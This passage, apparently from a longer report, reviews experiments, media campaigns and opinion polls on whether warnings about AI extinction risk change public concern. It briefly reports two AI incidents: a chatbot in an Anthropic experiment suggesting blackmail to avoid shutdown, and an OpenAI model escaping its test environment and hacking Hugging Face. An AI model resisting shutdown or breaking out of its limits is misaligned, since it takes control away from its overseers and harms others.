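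| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophic headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
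| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the February increase in capability is clearly larger than chance would explain. It is the opposite of what distraction would produce, because reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about present harms too.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is a poor reason to ignore the result. Contrast might explain the fall, since a biased hiring program may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for June, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. The experiments also differed in that half of the May participants were British, and each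 May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while the June participants rated all the statements.

The paper's title is therefore too strong, but the results support the more careful claim Hoes and Gilardi make in the text, that they find no consistent evidence of distraction.

Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophes but rated their impact about equally. Few harms are as bad as human extinction, so some participants were probably expressing a general unease about AI rather than comparing outcomes.

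The experiments also don't test whether warnings about extinction divert institutions from present harms, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most to its supporters. A survey participant can give both extinction and bias a high rating, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. A parliamentary committee could spend a year on superintelligence and neglect biased software even if every voter still cared about bias. Testing this would require records of hearings, news coverage and research budgets.

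### Frightening and hopeful articles

Advocates disagree about whether to frighten people. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared the tones of AI warnings for her dissertation, which she summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dealt only with the risks, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

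The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the frightening article's readers gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. However, readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, perhaps because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Support for the pause was higher among participants who felt more fear and lower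 among those who felt more hope. If this holds up, a campaign for ordinary regulation can be hopeful without losing support, but a campaign to stop development depends more on frightening people.

That conclusion is tentative because Johanna randomised which article people read, not what they felt. People who already distrusted AI may have felt more fear while reading and also supported a pause for reasons unrelated to that fear. She used one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may have mattered, as a commenter from an advocacy group pointed out. She also warns that this was her first study of this kind, done over a summer, and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the participants.

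Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four alarming texts, which took about three minutes. He asked how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks, and 79% said it had increased. Every group read a warning, which makes the random assignment less useful. The question also invites people to report a change whether or not one occurred, and twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

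Wilson found no statistically significant difference between the four texts, though a story about gradual loss of control scored highest. He still concludes that short texts moderately increase concern, citing an effect size, Cohen's f, as evidence. But in his analysis Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would be zero if all four had increased concern by the same amount.

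### Which warnings people say would move them to act

A message can make people think extinction is more likely without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

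The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four of the eighteen messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

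The test randomized only which messages respondents saw. Respondents saw sixty messages in all, counting repeats, with each message appearing about three times on average. There was no control group that saw no messages, so the test can't show whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to sign a petition. It measures only what people say would motivate them, relative to the other messages shown. Existential risk could rank last of six and still have some effect, so the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that such messages raise perceived risk.

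Each theme had three messages, so the wording of one can greatly affect the theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues report that a single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, significantly lowered the average for mental health. A better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher, but the scores were low across so many groups that wording is unlikely to explain everything.

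They attribute the result to people's tendencies to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But they admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. Johanna's results count against a strong version of the claim about death, because her frightening article raised perceived risk more than her hopeful one did.

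Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result. They take extinction seriously and want to mobilise the public, and they argue that anger about AI's effects on jobs and children could lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks. Their results support this strategy over ControlAI's, which is to talk only about extinction. They concede that campaigns about everyday harms could achieve only measures such as parental controls for chatbots. ControlAI objects to half-measures for much the same reason, and a test of which message people prefer cannot show whether that objection is right.

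### Surveys before and after a warning

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know more about existential threats. Each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched a real news item on the subject, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

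Georgiadis also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants, on average. She asked them twice to rank events that could cause human extinction, and counted an increase if they ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time. She counted everyone else as unaffected, including people who ranked AI lower. If a video had no effect but people answered inconsistently, 30% might rank AI higher the second time, 30% lower and 40% the same. Her method would then show increased awareness in 30% of viewers. The average probability avoids this problem because decreases cancel out increases.

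In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. An article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine had the largest effect, raising the average estimate by 11 percentage points. Items from CNN and CNBC raised it by about 9 points. The Observatory attributes much of the variation to trust in the outlet. But another article in Time, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's own director, Otto Barten, raised the estimate by only about 4 points, roughly as much as an article from Fox News. Only 50 people read each item, too few to rank the items with much confidence.

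Participants in both studies named possible causes of human extinction before they saw the Observatory's material. In December 2022, 6.9% of them named AI. Four months later, 12.3% of the new participants did. The increase therefore wasn't a reaction to the material or an attempt to please anyone. The Observatory suggests that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT caused it, though people had also begun to use ChatGPT themselves.

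In a more careful academic test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday packet" with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. They kept only the 97 people who passed a reading test. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, which is the advocates' main concern.

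Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions of AI's social effect had changed than if they hadn't. The Bayes factor for safety testing was 37, but it is less trustworthy than it seems. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so part of the fall may come from the questions themselves. Hou and colleagues could have removed this problem by comparing the Doomsday group with participants they had randomly assigned to read neutral articles about AI, but they analysed the Doomsday group by itself.

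People who know the subject well seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### An advocate's evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 to measure the effect of Soares's own appearance. Soares summarised his and Yudkowsky's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

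Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Their average confidence in their estimates also rose slightly.

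People who knew the least about the subject raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but two people out of ten are too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

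The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and an average of 16.2%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People who choose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to find its argument more plausible than other people do. Many of those who would dismiss the argument did not attend, and a talk to them might have had no effect or hardened their views.

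About 180 people attended, and 89 of them, roughly half, answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If nobody outside the 89 changed their mind, the average rise for the whole audience was about 3 points instead of 6.

Those who stayed may have wanted to please the speaker. They had listened to him for an hour before answering the same question again, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares accept that the survey's anonymity reduces this pressure but can't eliminate it. The large rise among newcomers doesn't rule out this explanation either. Someone with no settled opinion is easier to persuade, but also has less of a view to set aside when going along with the speaker. People reported their prior knowledge only after the event, which could have changed how much they thought they had known.

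Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than if people were equally likely to move up or down. With 29 rises and 6 falls, luck is an implausible explanation. But the result would be the same whether people moved because of the argument or out of politeness.

Soares's authorship is a further reason for caution, because he had a stake in the result and helped decide what to measure and how to describe it. He would also have had less reason to publish if the talk had changed nobody's mind. In the paper's favour, it reports the experts' reaction and lists most of these weaknesses. A better study would use an independent analyst and have a random half of the audience answer before the talk and the other half afterwards. Nobody would then see the same question twice, and comparing the two halves would give a randomised estimate of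 the talk's effect.

### Opposing and reassuring messages

Outside experiments, people who hear a warning about AI often hear somebody dispute it. Of the studies here, only the Harvard event included such a challenge. Kestin raised objections to Soares, for example that language models may be better at interpreting human goals because they learn from human writing. The average estimate still rose, but no group heard Soares without the objections, so the survey can't show how much they weakened his case. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts took the objections more seriously than others did, which is plausible but based on two people.

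Researchers have tested messages that reassure people about AI much less than warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts for and against safety rules. The script against the rules promised rapid progress in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises and rejected the idea of AI as an infinitely patient tutor for children.

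This result is weak evidence about reassurance in general. Engagious set out to test a case for safety rules and itself describes the opposing arguments as weak, so advocates of rapid development could fairly ask to write their own script. Bender and Marcus would also object that the script doesn't represent their view. They too consider many of the industry's promises exaggerated, so participants who scoffed at miracle cures were partly agreeing with them. To test their scepticism properly, researchers would need to tell people that AI is too limited to be an existential threat and measure whether their fear of extinction falls.

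The same focus groups suggest that a real incident persuades some people more than a famous name. In the first round, the safety script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

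The availability heuristic would explain this reaction. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and reports neither the number of participants nor any comparison group. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Like Johanna's experiment, this suggests that a campaign for moderate regulation doesn't need people to fear extinction.

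Bender and other sceptics object to describing AI systems in human terms, partly because it may lead people to overestimate what the systems can do. Hou and colleagues ran a good randomised test of this concern, giving 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used phrases such as "how they think", and the others replaced these with mechanical descriptions. With results for the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Reading one article that described AI in human terms didn't make it seem much more capable or dangerous, though such language may still be inaccurate and its effect may build up over years.

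### From one exposure to years of repetition

Most of these studies asked for people's opinions within minutes of the message, so they can't show how long a change lasts. Georgiadis did not measure this either, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. More recent evidence on other subjects is less encouraging for advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people five to ten months after they discussed an issue in writing with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI system's effect had shrunk substantially, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. If the effects of AI warnings fade at a similar rate, a single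 podcast appearance would have little remaining effect on listeners' opinions by the following year.

Advocates repeat themselves partly for this reason, and the eventual effect of repetition depends on quantities that a single exposure doesn't reveal. Suppose that each exposure raises a person's estimate of the risk by b percentage points, and that a share s of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the total effect just after each one approaches

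b / (1 − s).

With b = 7, which is close to the average rise in both Georgiadis's study and the Harvard survey, the total levels off at 14 points if half the effect survives between exposures and at 70 if 90% survives. If later exposures only restore what has faded, the total never exceeds 7. An experiment with one exposure estimates b but can't distinguish between these three outcomes. Assuming that b stays constant also likely overstates advocates' influence, since experiments on repetition find that later exposures add less.

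Years of campaigning differ from an experiment in other ways too. People choose what to watch, so an advocate's later appearances may mostly reach those who already agree. Opponents respond, and events make the warning look more or less credible. People also talk to each other, whereas an experiment deliberately isolates each participant and so cannot detect an availability cascade. How well an advocate persuades participants in an experiment may therefore be a poor guide to whether they could start one.

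Surveys over longer periods reflect all these influences but can't separate them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that people became less willing to accept the use of AI and more insistent on human control, especially in medicine. The researchers think that news reports of errors and bias probably contributed, but they did not test this. People had also had a year to try the chatbots, which may have changed their views.

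A campaign with a large advertising budget could learn more by choosing cities at random, advertising in them for a year, and periodically surveying people there and in other cities. The measured effect would then include some of the influence of conversations between neighbours. The design still would not measure the effects of national television and popular podcasts, because they reach every city.

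## Media reach and opinion polls, 2023 to 2026

From 2025, organisations that warn about AI paid popular video creators to reach more people. Several measures of public concern about AI were higher in 2026 than in 2025, but the connection to these paid campaigns is weaker than the timing suggests. The largest recorded rise in concern came before they began, and the wording of a question can double the share of people who seem to fear extinction.

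### Paying for an audience

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid for in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Videos made with creators have titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

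The two paid videos together had roughly 400 times as many views as the whole channel, but this shows the value of an established audience more than public interest in the subject. Regular viewers of SciShow watch it for many kinds of science, and plenty of them would have watched an episode about something else. View counts can also include repeat views and people who stop watching after a few seconds. YouTube has viewers all over the world, so the totals don't show how many live in the countries where ControlAI is lobbying.

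The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays for content on a larger scale. It has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. During those weeks, 60% of their content had to be about AI's impact on society.

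Much of this content isn't about extinction. The Frame Fellowship's 60% could include videos about workplace automation, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs. Other videos backed by AI safety groups explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. Counting every view as exposure to the argument about extinction would overstate the campaign's reach.

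The sums are also small compared with earlier spending. According to the Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to make elite institutions take existential risk from AI seriously. The attempt to persuade the general public is newer, so it can't explain changes in opinion before 2025.

Unpaid coverage is harder to count. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2025, but the list only ranks books against others sold that week. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the possible threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but trailer views don't show how many people saw the film. Podcasts and long interviews give advocates time to make a full argument, and some hosts invite people on both sides. On his personal channel, Green has done unpaid interviews with Senator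 Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype and one of the book's authors.

Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees at Soares's Harvard event and found that 93% thought beforehand that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 96% afterwards. Few were left to persuade on that point. Through sponsored videos on general science channels, advocates probably reach more people who have never considered the question, but they have less time to make the case.

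### How a title selects for alarm

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the Frame fellows about a video that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz found a more dramatic detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. The video then reached 10 million views.

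Nobody showed the two titles to comparable groups of viewers, so the new word may not be the only cause. YouTube sometimes recommends an old video more widely for reasons unrelated to its title. Speakers are also more likely to tell a conference about a title change that seemed to work, like Spartz's, than about one that didn't.

Even so, it illustrates how alarm can spread without anyone meaning to exaggerate. If fear attracts viewers, a creator who tries several titles and keeps the most popular will tend to favour frightening ones. The public then hears about the most alarming details in the research far more often than its ordinary findings. This selection can also distort the advocates' argument. Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, whereas "murder" suggests malice.

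Sceptics face the same incentive. A video that calls the whole industry a fraud may attract more viewers than one about modest gains in productivity. If so, cautious forecasts attract fewer viewers on both sides of the debate, and view counts are a poor measure of the quality of an argument.

Large view counts don't imply a large effect on national opinion. Spartz's video, the documentary trailer and ControlAI's two sponsored videos had 19.2 million views between them. Even if each view came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached 7% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. If one viewer in ten gave a more worried answer to a pollster as a result, the national figure would rise by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small a change for most polls to detect. This estimate leaves out news coverage and conversations between friends, so a larger effect would depend on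 people passing the message on.

### The reach of sceptics and the industry

Some people who dismiss the danger reach an audience without paying for it, because news organisations repeat what a president says. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes in its report of a national poll. AI companies also advertise their products, and an advertisement for a helpful chatbot can reassure people without mentioning risk.

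Political money is easier to compare. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and one aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen's venture capital firm has about $125 million. That would cover FLI's planned spending on creators for more than a century. The comparison shows which camp has more to spend but not which reaches more people, because the committee's money is for elections and FLI's is for videos.

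This money also doesn't help every sceptic. Bender, Gebru and Marcus, who criticise the AI companies, rely on books, articles, interviews and their own followers.

### What repeated questions show

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat a question in the same words. The longest series in the table below comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. Pew asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results since 2021. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

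Pew has also repeated questions about how much Americans have heard about AI (Pew Research Center, 2025) and how they expect it to affect jobs (Pew Research Center, *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 2026).

Other organisations have shorter series. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports surveys that Gallup runs with Bentley University. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* in 2025.

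| Pollster or sponsor | Answer measured | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Has heard or read "a lot" about AI | 26% (December 2022), 33% (summer 2023), 40% (August 2024), 47% (June 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
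| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley University | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | 75% (before 2025), 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals: 42% (2023), 61% (2026). Conservatives: 45% (2023), 44% (2026) |
| Fathom | Feelings about AI | Positive: 32%, then 36% a year later. Concerned: 30%, then 33% |

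Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then barely moved for three years. Most of the rise came from people with mixed feelings, since the share who were equally excited and concerned fell from 46% to 36%. The increase from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could be chance. Pew's margin of error was 1.6 points in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026, so the margin for the difference is

√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points,

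which is larger than the change.

The one large rise in concern followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI also released GPT-4, FLI called for a pause, Time published Yudkowsky's article, Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on extinction. Any of these could have contributed. Pew did not ask the question every month, so its data can't show whether concern rose before or after the warnings.

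Hearing more about AI did not reliably make people more concerned. From 2023 to 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 14 points, but the share who were more concerned than excited fell by two points. People may have heard good and bad news in similar amounts. Or some who were already concerned may have become much more so. That change would not show up in Pew's results because their answer would stay the same.

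Gallup's series fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, then almost returned to its starting level in 2026. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which repeated warnings gradually raised public concern. Concern could have faded until advocates renewed their campaign, or people could have got used to chatbots over two years before a bad year for the technology's reputation.

Young adults' views changed the most. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Worry about finding work is a plausible reason for the change, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may also become more willing to believe that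 it will destroy jobs.

YouGov's series is the most relevant to the alarmed thesis because it concerns the end of humanity. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives. A cause that affected everyone alike, such as more capable chatbots, would not produce this pattern by itself. Conservatives may have heard the same warnings but trusted a Republican president who dismissed them. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI as its leading companies grew closer to his administration. The theory of cultural cognition predicts such a split but doesn't explain why conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023.

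Other polls from September 2026 differ on the size of the divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that opinions about AI did not closely follow party in a survey from the same week. The CBS survey covered many topics, including competition with China and medical discoveries, on which the parties may be closer.

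Fathom's figures show why it is unsafe to compare levels of concern from different pollsters. In its 2025 report, 36% of people were positive about AI and 33% were concerned. In Pew's survey that year, concerned people outnumbered excited people by five to one. Both organisations also let people report mixed feelings. Differences in wording or sampling must account for much of the gap, so comparing an old Pew figure with a new Fathom one would wrongly suggest that concern had collapsed.

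### How many Americans fear extinction

In September 2026, public warnings by Anthropic employees and a call by the company's chief executive to slow development made the risk of human extinction a major news story. Pollsters asked about it repeatedly over the following weeks. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico, as reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month, and Ipsos surveyed Americans for ABC News and The Washington Post in October. A year earlier, YouGov had asked 1,128 adult citizens a different kind of question in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

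| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | The most likely causes of human extinction, choosing up to three | AI 16%, pandemic 26%, climate change 34%, nuclear war 55% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The degree of risk that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether AI's potential threat to human survival concerns them | Concerned 73% |
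| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 2026 | Whether the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction | High risk 33% |

The last two results are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 2% may be very concerned about it without calling it high. The Ipsos figure is close to the 37% in the Politico poll who considered the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. So around a third of Americans seem to regard the danger as substantial, and about another third are uneasy about it.

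YouGov's figure is lower partly because people could choose only three causes. A person who thinks AI might well cause extinction could still choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead. The survey also took place a year earlier, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from events.

Responses to policy questions depend just as much on the answers offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News found that Americans preferred to slow AI down and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Campaigners for a pause will cite the Politico poll and their opponents the CBS poll, though many people would probably give both answers.

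### The claim that concern fell from 67% to 36%

According to a claim that circulates among people who work on AI safety, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction became more common. If true, this would be bad news for those who give such warnings.

Seismic's survey could not have shown this decline on its own, because it had only one round of interviews. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it took place in June 2025 and covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The earlier figure of 67% must therefore come from a separate survey. People who repeat the claim name neither that survey nor the question its respondents answered.

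Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, describe the trend differently. In a November 2025 paper, they and their co-authors wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, citing Seismic's report as one source. They argue in the paper that messages about extinction work badly. A fall to 36% would have been excellent evidence for that argument, so it is hard to see why they would have left it out. They do mention other research that suggests a decline in concern about AI's harms, but they don't mention that concern about loss of control has halved.

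Different questions could produce the two percentages even if nobody changed their mind. Quinnipiac and Ipsos polls taken within weeks of each other found 73% and 33%, a gap larger than the supposed fall. An American survey from 2023 and a five-country average from 2025 would also differ partly because they cover different countries. Unless both figures come from the same question, put to comparable people, they are not evidence that the warnings failed.

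### Agreement without urgency

Poll answers about AI destroying humanity are a poor guide to political pressure, because people can agree that it may happen without treating it as a priority. The 17% in the Politico poll who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would represent about 46 million American adults. One percent of that group would be 460,000 people, far more than have attended any protest about AI. Some may feel powerless, and others may have picked an extreme answer carelessly, as people do in online surveys.

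Salience is better measured by asking people to rank AI against other issues. In Seismic's 2025 survey, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. Asked about AI specifically, 60% of respondents were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while existential risk ranked lowest.

The Seismic Foundation aimed to mobilise the public with this survey, as it did with its message tests. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, says the survey identified the five groups closest to taking civic action on AI.

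The Ipsos poll produced a similar order without that motive. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came lowest at 33%. However, these figures measure how likely each outcome seems, so a person could consider extinction the least likely and still care about it most.

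Loss of control was a more prominent concern in a later international poll by Public First. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June 2026 that loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This doesn't directly contradict Seismic's result, because people can fear losing control of AI without expecting to die from it. It does suggest that campaigners would find more agreement about control than about extinction. Attitudes may also have changed in the year between the two surveys.

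Internet searches are another rough measure of salience, since searching takes a little effort and isn't a response to a leading question. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after FLI's pause letter, the CAIS statement and the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news organisations reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine.

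Low numbers for one phrase don't prove a lack of interest, because a worried person might have typed "will AI kill us" instead. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" is more informative. It followed stories about identifiable victims, after more than two years of warnings from prominent scientists and executives about a danger to all of humanity. This supports the view that concrete cases are more likely than general warnings to make people look for a political response. But the stories also received heavy news coverage, which may explain some of the rise, and the search data don't show what kind of regulation people had in mind.

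### What it would take to credit a campaign

Suppose that a campaign begins in January and concern about AI is six points higher in July. If concern was already rising by a point a month, the same increase would have happened without the campaign. An interrupted time series deals with this problem by using many earlier surveys to estimate where opinion was heading. In its simplest form, the model for the level of concern at time t is

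y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t).

T is the date the campaign starts, and D(t) is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. b is the existing trend, c is any immediate jump, d is any change in the trend, and e(t) is everything else. In the example, b is one point a month, and c and d are zero.

The method needs frequent surveys that ask the same question. Pew's series has only two readings before 2023, which are enough to draw a straight line but not to judge how much the series normally varies around it. Daily tracking is much more suitable. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on the company's surveys of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. It reports, among other attitudes, that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe.

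Even this would miss a small effect. Surveying 10,000 people over about 150 days means about 67 a day, or nearly 1,900 in four weeks. If half of them are concerned, the margin of error for a change between one four-week period and the next is about 3.2 points, before allowing for any trend. The effect estimated above for the 19.2 million video views is 0.7 points, and a pollster would need nearly 40,000 people in each period to bring the margin of error down to that level. A campaign could therefore have a real effect that no existing poll would detect.

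Larger samples would not separate the campaign's effect on opinion from the effects of other events. The warnings of September 2026 followed a summer of AI incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, and most of the autumn polls used questions first asked that month. To separate the effects, a researcher would need a comparison series that responds to general AI news but not to the campaign. In the United States, opinion about jobs could partly serve this purpose, because a campaign solely about extinction should have little direct effect on it.

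Expectations of job losses rose along with concern about AI in Gallup's 2026 survey. This makes it more plausible that both had a common cause, such as a weak job market for young people or a general loss of trust in AI companies. The advocates may also have contributed, since some of the creators they fund talk about work too.

Rising public concern can also prompt campaigns. The Inquirer reports that a surge of discontent with AI companies gave safety advocates a new chance to reach the public. If organisations advertise when people already seem receptive, concern will rise around the time of their campaigns even if nobody watches the videos. Choosing cities and starting dates at random would avoid this problem.

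Sponsored videos can't have caused the 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured, because the programmes that paid for them started about two years later. The open letters and interviews of 2023 and the new products are all possible causes, but annual polls can't separate their effects.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

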